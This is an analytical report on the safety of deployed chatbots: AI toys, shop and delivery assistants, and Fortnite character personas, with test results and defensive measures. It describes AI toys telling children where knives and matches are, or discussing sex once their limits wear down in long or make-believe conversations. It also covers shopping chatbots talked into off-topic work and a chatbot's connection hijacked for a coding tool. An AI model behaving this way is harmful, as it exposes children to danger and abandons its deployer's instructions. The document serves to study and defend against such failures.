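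Ubisoft had to alter a character in its Project Neo prototype because the character had become too seductive. Before release, a change like that takes some of the writers' time. After release, the character is someone's companion, so the studio should change as little as it can. Adding a check on replies leaves most of them as they were, while replacing the model changes all of them. If the studio releases the two changes separately, it can see which one players are complaining about. It could also replay old test conversations through the new model and have the character's writers compare the answers. It should tell players in advance what will be different. Keeping the old model available would please the most attached players, but they would still be using a model with the old fault.

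Updates cannot prevent every loss. PC Gamer imagines a studio that can no longer afford the data-centre bill for a character whom players have visited every day for ten years. If the model had run on the players' own machines, they could have kept him, along with any flaws the studio never managed to fix.

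## Talking toys: voice characters made for children

Several toys that run on language models have answered when asked where the matches are. A four-year-old who asks a teddy bear this probably just wants to know, unlike the players SpiralAI complained about, who were trying to make Ryza misbehave.

Mattel's Hello Barbie, a talking doll from 2015, sent a child's recorded speech to a server, which selected a reply from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. Newer toys also send speech over the internet, but a commercial language model generates the reply. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested some of these toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that has published an annual toy safety report for four decades.

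### Three toys and two lengths of conversation

The researchers bought four toys for less than $200 each. One could not stay connected to the internet, which left three: Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio (unrelated to the chatbot of the same name); Miko 3, a wheeled robot with a screen; and Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy.

They asked the toys where to find dangerous household objects, such as knives, matches and pills, and what they knew about sex, drugs and violence. They asked about these mature subjects both at the start of a conversation and during conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. They set the child's age to five on Grok and Miko, but Kumma had no age setting.

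| | Grok | Miko 3 | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age range in the marketing | 3–12 | 5–10 | None given |
| Dangerous objects it helped to find | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags |
| Mature subjects, early on | Changed the subject | Usually suggested asking an adult | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
| Mature subjects, long conversation | Kept its limits | Remembered too little for a long conversation | Discussed sex in detail |
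| When it records | Whenever it is on | After hearing its name | While the child holds a button |
| What a parent can read | Full transcripts | Summaries of activity | Nothing |

When asked where to find knives, Kumma named two likely places in a kitchen and advised asking an adult for help. It explained step by step how to strike a match after the testers switched it from its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to one from the French company Mistral. FoloToy offered that choice in the bear's web settings, so a parent could change the toy's protections without realising it. The sexual conversations took place on GPT-4o. When the testers introduced a subject, the bear explained it, added practices they had not mentioned and asked a question that invited them to continue.

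The answer about matches is more serious than the one about knives, because a child who learns to strike a match gains a dangerous skill, while most five-year-olds already know that there are knives in the kitchen. But a toy could refuse both questions with little loss. Unlike a murder suspect in a detective game, who has to talk about knives, a teddy bear can send the child to a parent every time, and hardly anyone would mind if some of the questions it refused were harmless.

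### Kumma leaves the shop for a week

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and then its other AI toys, and its chief executive, Larry Wang, promised an internal safety audit, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models because the company had broken OpenAI's policies.

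FoloToy soon put the bear back on sale. Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale* quotes the company's description of the break as "a full week of rigorous review, testing and reinforcement" of its safety software, and makes fun of how short that is. FoloToy also pointed out that it was the only one of the three companies to suspend sales. OpenAI seems to have restored the company's access to GPT, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*.

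A week is long enough to fix particular answers. In December PIRG tried Kumma again, and *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that it no longer explained matches or sexual fetishes. That result calls for caution, because PIRG had published those subjects a month earlier and FoloToy could have passed by blocking them, much as Epic blocked particular words for Vader. Better evidence came a year later, when PIRG included Kumma in its 2026 tests and again found it improved, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*.

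The suspension also shows how much power a model's supplier has over a toy, and the limits of that power. OpenAI could cut off every Kumma from its models at once, including those already sold, which no retailer could do. But Kumma's owners could choose other companies' models, including the one that had explained matches. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that nobody under 13 may use its models, yet it allowed toy companies to build on them. Its policies require those companies to keep minors safe, and it offers tools for detecting harmful content, though the researchers could not establish whether toy makers have to use them. According to Futurism, a further PIRG report on the suppliers, published in 2026, suggests that the leading AI companies do little to police what paying developers build.

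### Seven toys a year later

PIRG's next annual report, in November 2026, covered seven toys. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, did badly on both sexual topics and dangerous objects. The panda, a $120 stuffed animal, gave testers a ten-point list of places to look for knives and told them how to light a match, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The bunny is sold for children aged three and up. PIRG had already found problems with it in December 2025, a month after finding problems with Kumma, so Alilo had almost a year to fix it.

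The other toys had less dramatic faults. The Ebloma ILY Yeti mostly refused to discuss mature subjects but suggested where to find dangerous objects. Miko 3 had improved, and parents could now switch off its chatbot and keep the built-in games and stories.

Reports of the results differ on how many toys failed. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* mentions two that gave sexual information and told testers where to find dangerous items. Kiến Thức's *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao*, a Vietnamese report, quotes PIRG's Maryland branch as saying that all seven revealed where to find hazards such as matches, knives, bleach and batteries. Both reports can be true if only two toys failed on both subjects and the list of hazards is broad. Small batteries can kill a child who swallows them, but telling a child where the batteries are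 is a much smaller mistake than giving a lesson on matches.

Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed listings for the toys PIRG had flagged. By early December, Amazon was removing most children's AI toys and requiring brands to get approval before selling them. IBTimes UK names eight brands among the removals, not including FoloToy.

### Failures that need no attacker

Kumma said where to find knives when asked directly, without any trickery. It makes sense to keep the word jailbreak for deliberate attempts, because developers look for those differently, by having security testers think up ways around a refusal. To find failures like Kumma's, they would test ordinary conversations in which a child asks a question, misunderstands the answer and asks again.

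The results include several failures that a search for clever attacks would miss, such as one in which the user did nothing wrong. Miko 3 starts listening when it hears "Hey Miko", but it sometimes misheard this as the name of a shooting game for people aged 17 and over. When one tester asked it to dance, it described how players of that game can celebrate. The toy did not mention the game's violence, but it asked one tester whether they enjoyed playing.

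Repeating a question, as young children often do, can also be enough to get past a toy's limits. WPXI's *Amazon pulls AI toys until proven safe* (2026) describes a test in which the reporter Justin Gray asked a toy where the matches were. The toy first said it was there for fun stories and learning, but eventually it told him where people usually keep matches and asked whether he would like to know how they work.

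Pretend play is the most awkward case because it is normal for children but can also get some toys past their refusals. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, put more than 600 prompts to five toys sold on Amazon. Most of the toys refused direct questions about sex or violence, but some discussed sex in detail or acted out violent scenes once the tester had started a game of make-believe, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon pulls most children's AI toys and tightens rules for sellers*. Adults who want to get around a model's refusals often present the request as part of a story. Children often make up stories with no such purpose, and toy makers encourage it. The Amazon listing for Contixo's AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat for children as young as three, advertised "safe roleplay", but adult researchers for NBC News got the toy to describe historical atrocities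 in graphic detail.

Murray and colleagues cite a New York Times reporter whose friend got another Curio toy to say where to find bleach and guns, but only by questioning it more aggressively than a young child probably would. Manufacturers should fix this too, but answers that any child could get just by asking are more urgent.

A toy company needs a test made mostly of ordinary children's talk, with mumbled words, abrupt changes of subject, repeated questions and long games in which the toy pretends to be a pirate. It can then add deliberate attacks of the kind an older sibling might try.

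### Why the fortieth minute is harder than the first

Kumma was fairly guarded about sex early in a conversation and explicit later. In KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, PIRG researcher R.J. Cross described the same pattern in the two worst toys of 2026. Both began as if they were talking to a child and then lost that context. The bunny's limits began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40.

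Part of the reason is that more replies bring more chances for a mistake. The model's input also changes. Suppose the developer's instructions are 300 words long, and the child and the toy together speak 100 words a minute. After one minute, the instructions make up 75% of the text the model reads. After 40 minutes, they make up 7%, if the software keeps the whole conversation. These percentages don't measure how well the model will follow the instructions, because it doesn't give every word equal weight. But the 4,000 words of conversation also affect its replies, and if the talk has turned adult, they suggest a different listener from the five-year-old in the instructions. The conversation includes the toy's own replies, so one lapse makes the next more likely, as with Ryza.

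Murray and colleagues quote an August 2025 statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows.

PIRG's tests support this but can't show how large the effect is. The testers rightly asked similar questions early and late, but they published no counts. In the most explicit conversation, they also raised several sexual subjects and pressed harder, so some of the decline came from what they said rather than the time that had passed. In a cleaner experiment, testers would talk to the toy about dinosaurs for 40 minutes before asking about the matches, then compare its answers over many runs with those it gives when the same question comes first.

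Not every toy got worse in longer conversations. Grok kept to its limits. It discussed glorious death in Norse mythology, but when a tester asked about having weapons as a Norse warrior, it steered the game back to make-believe without them. Miko 3 could barely hold a long conversation. When a tester told it his favourite colour and immediately asked what it was, the robot could not answer. Such poor recall makes the toy less engaging, but it also means that each question reaches the model almost as if it were the first.

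The GoLabs panda, at the other extreme, could resume a conversation a month later, and switching it off and on did not restore its limits once they had weakened. If an adult or a teenager had spent an evening wearing down those limits, a younger child could pick up the panda the next day and continue from there without saying anything unusual. A parent who tested it when it was new would have found its limits intact.

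A developer can address this without giving the toy Miko's memory. The software can repeat the child's age and the main rules alongside each new message. It can clear the conversation after a while and keep only harmless facts, such as the dog's name. A separate filter can also judge each reply without access to the earlier conversation, so that it is as strict at minute 40 as at minute one. That filter would catch an explicit description but could miss "in the top drawer, on the left", which is dangerous only as an answer to a particular question. Giving the filter the child's last question as well would catch most such cases.

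Some toys also prolonged conversations. When testers said they were leaving, Grok sometimes proposed another activity, and Miko 3 said it would be sad. When one tester wanted to go and play with friends, Miko started a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues treat this behavior as a risk to children's development, but it also keeps the child talking into the period when a toy's limits are weakest. Cross told KERO that the 2026 Miko was no longer clingy.

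### What a microphone adds

Many toys transcribe speech before the model reads it, so a misheard word can slip past a list of banned words or trigger it by mistake. Several testers encountered Miko's error with its own name, one of them even after setting up a feature meant to tune the robot to its owner's voice. A developer who tests a toy by typing questions skips transcription. It would be better to play recordings of real children, with a television on in the background, and compare how often the toy refuses the same question when spoken and when typed.

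Speech also causes timing problems. In a University of Cambridge study, described in a May 2026 article excerpted on SoylentNews, children played with Gabbo, another Curio toy. Gabbo handled turn-taking badly, and the misunderstandings disrupted their games. This is mainly an annoyance, but a toy that hears only half a question may answer the wrong one.

A toy's age setting may not match the child who is speaking. If a parent sets the age to five and a ten-year-old takes the toy, the setting stays at five. Epic requires parental permission before younger children can talk to Vader, but permission to use a product doesn't identify who is using it. Software could estimate age from the voice, but it would make mistakes, and the company would have to analyse even more of the child's speech. Although a ten-year-old will find it tiresome, the safest choice is to treat every speaker as the youngest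 child the toy is sold for.

Parents may also lack a full record of what a voice toy says. A typed chat stays on the screen, but Kumma left no record of what it said. Miko's app gave only summaries, and in a week when the testers used the robot for more than an hour, the app reported 19 minutes. Curio provided full transcripts almost at once, and Murray and colleagues found them reasonably accurate. But in Common Sense Media's 2026 tests of five other toys, the transcripts often left out words or whole sentences, so a parent could read one carefully and still miss something important.

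Finally, the toys differ in when they listen. Kumma recorded only while someone held a button in its paw, which gives the child the most control. Grok listened whenever it was on. It several times joined a conversation between the testers, and once gave its opinion of another toy. The toy's model can therefore pick up speech from people who aren't talking to it and, in principle, from a television or video, which makes prompt injection possible. PIRG reported no cases of this, but a button would prevent most of them and would also stop the toy from recording family conversations at dinner.

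### The stored conversations

Transcripts help parents supervise a toy, but someone has to store them. Curio said it deleted recordings promptly after converting them to text and kept the text for 90 days unless a parent deleted it sooner. Miko's policy allowed the company to keep biometric data, such as face scans, for up to three years. Murray and colleagues could find no policy for Kumma. Several companies may handle the same conversation. Curio listed four outside firms, including OpenAI, that might collect or keep children's information.

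One toy company has already exposed such records. In January 2026, Wired reported that two security researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, had found that anyone with a Google account could log in to the web portal of Bondu, which makes a talking stuffed toy, and read other families' conversations. The portal exposed more than 50,000 transcripts, along with details such as children's names and birth dates. Bondu took it down within minutes of hearing from the researchers and reopened it the next day with a proper check on who was logging in. The company said it had found no sign that anyone besides the researchers had used the gap.

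This fault had nothing to do with the language model, and Bondu's toy would still have exposed what children told it even if it had refused every improper question. Children confide in a toy that calls itself their friend, so its logs may contain things they have told nobody else. A stranger who read the logs could also learn what a child likes and use that to win the child's trust more easily.

Storing nothing, as Epic does with Vader, would avoid this danger, but parents would have no transcripts to read. As a compromise, a toy company could keep transcripts for a week or two, encrypted so that only the parent's phone can decrypt them. The company could then no longer check how the toy behaves, unless parents chose to send in the conversations that worried them.

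### How far to trust the tests

The manufacturers' replies have been mostly conciliatory. Curio told CapRadio (*Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children*, 2026) that it supports clearer industry standards on parental control, data collection and "independent evaluation". FoloToy presented its week-long suspension of sales as proof of responsibility, and Miko added its switch. A company can welcome standards in general terms without changing its products, so the changes to the toys are better evidence of what the companies took from the criticism.

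PIRG campaigns on these products and is open about its view of them. In ConsumerAffairs' *Toy safety concerns are changing*, Cross says that AI has good uses but that "talking companion toys for young children are not among them". Common Sense Media is also an advocacy group, and its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the whole category an unacceptable risk. Both groups have a reason to publish the worst replies they can get from the toys. But PIRG printed long extracts from its conversations, admitted that a child would be unlikely to use some of its testers' words, and reported the improvements in Kumma and Miko even though they did not help its case.

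The larger weakness is that adults did the testing, although PIRG consulted specialists in child development and had understandable reasons not to use children. It also tried only a handful of toys. Because a toy can answer the same question differently each time, a few conversations show what it can say but not how often it says it. The Cambridge researchers did watch children play with Gabbo, and it did not talk to them about drugs. But the researchers were present during play, and Gabbo's maker also makes Grok, a toy that had done comparatively well in PIRG's tests.

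Explicit replies may therefore be rare in ordinary play, but that is not very reassuring for a product that sells well. Miko says it has sold more than 700,000 units. If each of those toys were used for an hour a week and said something seriously harmful once in 100,000 hours, about seven children would hear it every week. A few adults testing the toy over a few afternoons could not tell it from a perfectly safe one.

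## Shop and delivery chatbots used outside their job

Parents expect a talking toy to chat about almost anything, but a retailer wants its website assistant to discuss orders and products, and usually pays for every off-topic answer. At first, people led these assistants off topic mainly to post screenshots. By 2026, some programmers were trying to get useful work out of them.

### Embarrassment, promises and liability

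In December 2023, visitors to a Californian Chevrolet dealer's website found that its chatbot would agree to nearly anything. Boing Boing (2023) reported that it agreed to sell one visitor a car for a dollar and another a Tesla, and wrote a third some fan fiction about a racing driver. The chatbot had no way to hand over a car, so the dealer was embarrassed but lost no cars. Other dealers used the same chatbot and had to switch it off one by one, so anyone who found a trick on one site could try it on the rest.

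A month later, a customer of the delivery company DPD asked its chatbot about a missing parcel and got no useful answer. He then got it to swear and write a poem about how bad DPD was. The company blamed an update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. A large audience saw DPD's own chatbot insult the company, though the exchange didn't commit DPD to anything or affect its deliveries.

Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information without anyone attacking it. The passenger, whose grandmother had died, asked about bereavement fares, and the chatbot replied that the passenger could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. A page linked in the same reply explained that the airline's policy did not allow this. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words,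 and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning is easy to follow, because the passenger had no reason to doubt an ordinary answer about fares, unlike an offer of a car for a dollar, which hardly anyone would rely on.

Even if a chatbot agrees to an absurd request, the company can stop it from becoming an order. When a customer asked Taco Bell's ordering system for 18,000 cups of water, a human took over. Tedium (2025) argues that this handover, which people often describe as the AI crashing, is a sensible safeguard. A quantity limit in ordinary code would catch the same order more cheaply, just as code can check for the boatman's bell.

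### Free code from a shopping assistant

Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, is the best-documented case of a shopping chatbot being used outside its job. In March 2026, someone posted a formula Rufus had given for turning touch-sensor readings into data for a robot. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* reported that the formula was correct. Its reporter then got Rufus to explain how two families of computer processor differ. Rufus also began an answer about the AI bubble but stopped abruptly, and the reporter's other attempts failed. The unfinished answer suggests that a separate filter cut it off, though the model may simply have failed.

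CIO.com's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) reproduced the misuse in April. Visitors to Amazon had gotten its chatbot, Rufus, to write a short program and a complete recipe for spaghetti bolognese. Neither article reports a fix. Amazon renamed Rufus "Alexa for Shopping" in May, but the change may have been unrelated to the misuse.

It is also hard to say where a shop's business ends. One reader of Tom's Hardware objected that comparing processors is exactly what a shopping assistant is for. A recipe could help a customer who wants to buy the ingredients. The robot formula and the program are much more clearly outside a shop's business.

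Accounts conflict over whether Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering chatbot, could write computer code. In March 2026, a post spread that seemed to show it doing so. Chipotle told CIO.com that someone had Photoshopped the post, and that Pepper neither used generative AI nor could code. But Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported in June that Pepper did answer coding questions. According to the article, one developer worked out how Pepper's chat function communicated with Chipotle's servers, and another, Rob Dezendorf, used this to connect Pepper to a coding program. Gizmodo doesn't describe trying the tool.

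If Gizmodo is right, this was more serious than typing an odd question into a chat box, because a coding program can send requests all day. According to the article, Chipotle quickly changed its product so that nobody could reuse the connection. That change blocks other programs but doesn't limit the topics Pepper will discuss with a person in the chat window.

The lawyers Gizmodo consulted doubted that using a free public chatbot for unrelated tasks breaks the US anti-hacking law. One compared it to taking too many free cheese samples at Costco. Another thought Dezendorf's published guide to doing the same with other companies' chatbots was the greater risk, because it is evidence of intent. Chipotle could also claim a breach of its terms of use, but would struggle to show how much money it had lost.

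### Why the general abilities remain

According to Amazon, Rufus draws on Claude Sonnet, Amazon's Nova and a custom model built on its product catalogue. The first two are general models, which are useful to a shop because customers' requests can call for knowledge beyond the products themselves. To suggest a present for a nephew who has just started learning Python, for example, the assistant has to know that Python is a programming language and what beginners find difficult. A model with that knowledge can usually write a beginner's program too. The system prompt makes it less likely to do so but doesn't remove the ability.

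Ordinary safety training doesn't help much here either, because a recipe isn't dangerous. The rest of the model's training rewards it for being helpful, which works against the shop's instruction to stay on topic. Nik Kale, a security specialist quoted by CIO.com, calls such an instruction the AI equivalent of "a velvet rope".

A shop could instead run a small model built for its own subject. Kate Leggett of Forrester recommends this on CIO.com but says it is the most expensive option. Players of *Gandalf* also found narrow applications harder to attack, although those applications ran on general models.

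### How well instructions hold

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well instructions alone keep a model to its job. The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, such as one for a bank and one for booking medical appointments. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and shouldn't do, gave examples and supplied a stock refusal. They then sent each assistant legitimate questions, off-topic questions from a large collection of exams, and the same off-topic questions rewritten to look relevant to its job.

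| Model | Legitimate questions refused | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

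The best models of 2025 already followed such instructions well, and those of late 2026 are probably better. The cheaper models that a shop might prefer did much worse. GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of legitimate questions, while disguised requests easily got past Flash-Lite.

A single score can hide that difference. Lei and colleagues combine A, the share of legitimate questions that the assistant accepts, with R, the average of its two refusal rates:

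S = 2AR / (A + R).

GPT-4o mini scores 77 and Flash-Lite 80, although one would annoy customers and the other would entertain freeloaders.

A real shop would probably see higher false-positive rates than these. A model wrote the legitimate questions, and the researchers kept only those that three people all agreed were on topic. That excludes disputed questions, such as the one about processors, and an assistant is most likely to refuse those by mistake.

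Repeating the rules can help, but it can also make a chatbot refuse legitimate questions. Adding a reminder of the system prompt after each question raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and the model still refused fewer than 2% of legitimate ones. With the same reminder, Flash-Lite refused 43% of legitimate questions, and a Mistral model's refusals of legitimate questions in Hindi rose from a third to 81%. A shop should therefore test a reminder on its own model and in every language its customers use.

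Letting a model reason before it answers also had mixed effects. With reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 refused 38% of plain off-topic questions, down from 97% without it. The 30-billion-parameter version's refusal rate rose from 82% to almost 100%.

One lapse can also make the next more likely, as it did with Ryza and the toys. Llama-3.3, acting as a personnel department's assistant, refused 99.6% of undisguised off-topic questions, but only 53% after it had answered a disguised one. Mistral's refusal rate hardly changed. Clearing the conversation after an off-topic answer would remove this effect, but a customer mid-complaint would have to explain the problem again.

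### A check before the model

A separate classifier can check whether each message concerns the shop before the chatbot answers. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, trained one that compares the message with the assistant's system prompt, which lets the same classifier serve assistants with different jobs. Its training examples were generated by a language model, so a company can build such a check before it has any customer messages.

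The protein-data help desk described in *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) uses a language model to check whether each message is on topic. It accepts greetings and questions about structural biology but rejects sales pitches and job applications. The check runs before the software searches its documents, so the software doesn't run the later steps for rejected messages.

A language model catches more off-topic messages than an older type of classifier, but it also makes more false accusations. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) tested both on a public collection of requests, some of which fell outside everything the assistant could do. Claude caught 85.6% of these. RoBERTa, a smaller model trained for the task, caught 58.1%. The paper also gives a combined score, F, of 85.0 for Claude and 73.0 for RoBERTa. With R as the share caught, the share of flags that were correct is

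P = FR / (2R − F),

which gives about 84% for Claude and 98% for RoBERTa. So roughly one in six of the requests that Claude flagged was legitimate, compared with about one in 50 of RoBERTa's. In a shop where nearly everyone asks about an order, a larger share of the flags would be wrong, because there would be fewer real off-topic messages to find.

Another drawback of RoBERTa for a business that changes often is that it can only choose among the categories it was trained on. When the researchers moved it to a second application, it misclassified every request. Given only the new list of categories, Claude classified about 94% of them correctly.

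Giving a classifier a "none of these" option also helps it reject irrelevant requests. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), a hosted model accepted 92% of relevant requests but also 31% of irrelevant ones. With the extra option, it accepted only 19.5% of irrelevant requests, without rejecting more relevant ones. Two smaller models accepted only 1.5% and 3% of irrelevant requests, but they each rejected more than 30% of the relevant ones.

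### Answers from approved documents

Lei and colleagues treat an off-topic answer as a sign of lost control over a chatbot, which could lead to a case like Air Canada's. But answering questions about bereavement fares was part of the Air Canada chatbot's job, so even a perfect topic classifier would have let the question through. The airline needed a check on whether the answer matched its policy.

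One approach is to search a set of approved documents for relevant passages and instruct the model to answer only from them. The protein-data help desk does this and refers people elsewhere when its documents don't cover a question. The search gives the model the right facts to work from, and it returns no supporting passage for an unrelated request, such as one for a computer program. But the model may still not follow the instruction to use only those passages. *ELOQ* (2024) tested whether models could identify questions that the news articles supplied to them didn't answer. Adding two worked examples to the prompt made every model substantially more accurate than the plain instruction did.

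For promises about money, a company can go further and limit the model to choosing among approved answers, as Hello Barbie's server did. If the airline's lawyers had written the paragraph on bereavement fares, the model could still have picked the wrong paragraph, but it could not have invented a policy. This makes the conversation stiffer, which matters less to someone claiming a refund than to someone playing a game.

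### Training a model to decline

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared instructions with several kinds of training as ways to limit what a model will do. In one experiment, they allowed a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to do language tasks, such as summarising and judging the tone of a review. They trained it to refuse using examples from maths and programming, then tested it on kinds of request not covered by those examples, including quiz questions and recipes.

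| Method | Allowed requests refused | Maths and programming refused | Other off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning trains the model on good answers to allowed requests and a stock refusal for the rest. Preference training gives it a better and a worse reply to each request. Circuit breakers change the model's internal activity on forbidden requests so much that it can't produce a sensible answer. A probe is a small classifier trained to decide from the model's internal activity whether to refuse, without changing the model.

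Fine-tuning made the model very good at refusing the kinds of request it was trained to refuse but, if anything, worse at refusing new kinds than the instruction alone. A shop assistant trained only to decline programming requests might still write recipes. Fine-tuning worked much better when the examples of requests to refuse were more varied, so Yunis and colleagues recommend trying it, along with a probe, wherever varied examples are available.

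The two methods that generalised best have drawbacks. The probe refused almost a fifth of allowed requests, although it refused only 4% in a second experiment where the allowed tasks were maths and programming. Circuit breakers tend to produce nonsense instead of a refusal. For example, when asked for a letter to a younger self, the model just repeated a few words. A shop would have to detect such output and replace it with a polite message. None of the methods came close to perfect against deliberate attacks. The models tested were small ones from 2024, so the comparison between methods is more useful today than the percentages.

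### What a freeloader costs

Kale estimates that an ordinary customer-service exchange takes 200 to 300 tokens and a request for code more than 2,000. Suppose a shop has a million conversations a month, 5% of them from freeloaders, and that each conversation takes 250 tokens for a customer and 2,000 for a freeloader. The assumed price is $5 per million tokens, chosen for easy arithmetic, and the token costs below are proportional to it.

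The customers then use 237.5 million tokens, costing about $1,190, and the freeloaders use 100 million, costing $500. So 5% of the conversations account for 30% of the bill. This agrees with the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia's estimate, also in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot*, that 5% to 8% of traffic can account for a quarter or more of spending. If every conversation also includes a system prompt of 1,000 tokens, the freeloaders' share falls to 11%, because the prompt makes customers' conversations much more expensive.

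Kale says that this level of misuse would "blow a material hole" in a company's AI budget, but $500 is hardly a material amount for a shop with a million conversations a month. Nader Henein of Gartner doubts that the misuse will seriously strain budgets, since most large organisations either pay a flat rate or run their own models.

A topic filter could easily cost more than it saves here. If it wrongly refuses 1% of the 950,000 customers, 9,500 people get no answer. If one in ten of them contacts a human employee, at an assumed $5 each, the shop spends $4,750 to save at most $500. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026) suggests that companies may do best to ignore the freeloaders and concentrate on service, and for short chats these figures support that. A shop may still want the filter to avoid embarrassment, but it probably won't save money.

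### What a rate limit saves

The arithmetic changes when someone connects a chatbot to a coding program, because such a program holds long conversations and the model rereads the whole history before each reply. If each exchange adds 2,000 tokens, the number of tokens processed over n exchanges is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000n(n + 1).

Ten exchanges use 110,000 tokens and 50 use 2.55 million, so a conversation five times as long costs about 23 times as much. If 1,000 people each held one 50-exchange conversation a day, the shop would pay $12,750 a day, or $12.75 per person. Many suppliers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, which would lower the bill, but the cost would still rise steeply with the length of the conversation.

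| Limit | Tokens per person per day | Cost for 1,000 people over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,550,000 | $382,500 |
| Fresh conversation after ten exchanges | 550,000 | $82,500 |
| 20,000 tokens per person per day | 20,000 | $3,000 |

Restarting the conversation every ten exchanges saves 78%, even though people send just as many messages. The daily token allowance saves more than 99%. It covers 80 ordinary conversations of 250 tokens, so hardly any honest customer would notice it, but only four exchanges with a coding program. Unlike a topic filter, it doesn't depend on judging whether a request, such as one for a recipe, counts as shopping.

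People can get around both limits. A coding program can paste the old conversation into each new message, so the shop also needs a maximum message length. A daily allowance works only if the shop can tell people apart, and someone who isn't logged in can open another session. Requiring a login would help but would annoy customers who only want to know the opening hours.

A cap on the chatbot's total daily spending would work without identifying anyone. It would also stop a "denial of wallet" attack, in which someone sends expensive requests just to run up the bill. But the same attacker could then use up the budget early in the day and shut out every customer. When the cap is reached, the shop could switch from the model to ordinary menus and a parcel-tracking page, which cost almost nothing to run and would have helped DPD's customer more than the chatbot did.

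## Fortnite and Roblox in 2026: letting creators write the characters

In Fortnite, Epic now supplies the language model and the filters, while outside creators write the personas for characters on their islands, the games that people build and publish inside Fortnite. By contrast, a shop that writes its own assistant's instructions can rewrite them if the assistant hands out spaghetti recipes. Roblox, a platform for user-made games, has different rules and also lets creators use models that it doesn't run.

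### From experiment to published islands

Epic released its tool, called conversations, as an experiment on 16 April 2026. Creators could build and test characters but could not publish islands that used them until 30 July. Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) announced the change on 16 July, when Epic also added ready-made voices and personas for 36 of Fortnite's own characters. Independent actors performed the voices and agreed to their use, though VGC's *Fortnite has started adding AI voices to its NPCs* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the actors belonged to a union.

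The model behind the characters also changed during the year. In April, Epic Games said the characters used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which processed players' speech on Google's cloud. In July, VGC still described them as Gemini-powered. By late November, Epic was telling creators that it hosted the models itself. It did not name them, and the date of the switch is unclear.

Hosting the models lets Epic decide when to replace one, and players' voices no longer have to go to Google. But Epic must now do safety work that Google had partly done, such as blocking the worst content regardless of the customer's settings. Characters that creators tested on one model now run on another. If Epic made the switch after 30 July, every published character may have started behaving differently without its creator editing the persona.

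### What a creator writes

In June, Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* divided a persona into a personality prompt, which described the character, and a knowledge prompt, which described its surroundings. A character in a coffee shop might know that the place was full of cobwebs and broken furniture, and be excited about restoring it. By August, Epic had dropped the knowledge section from the overview and told creators to put what the character knows in the personality prompt. This makes little difference to security, because neither prompt can enforce limits on the character.

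A creator's code can also change the persona during play. Epic suggests using this for a personality shift or "corrupted knowledge". It would also suit a secret like John's membership in the Shadow Council. This makes testing harder, because the character a player meets late in a round may have instructions that nobody tried in the test window. Epic sets no limit on the number of facts. If code can switch 20 of them on or off independently, the character has 2²⁰ versions, or just over a million.

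The character's memory lasts for one round at most. Epic Games also lets a creator's code clear the conversation history earlier and keep chosen facts separately as "pinned" entries. For example, a creator could clear the history every ten minutes and pin only the fact that the player has found the missing cat. The character would still remember that fact, but the clearing would undo much of a player's effort to wear the character down.

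Structured outputs connect the conversation to the rest of the island. Epic Games' *Drive Gameplay with Structured Output in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* lists five kinds of value: a whole number, a decimal number, yes or no, a choice from a fixed list, and text. The creator decides whether the model must return a value with every reply or only when the conversation requires one.

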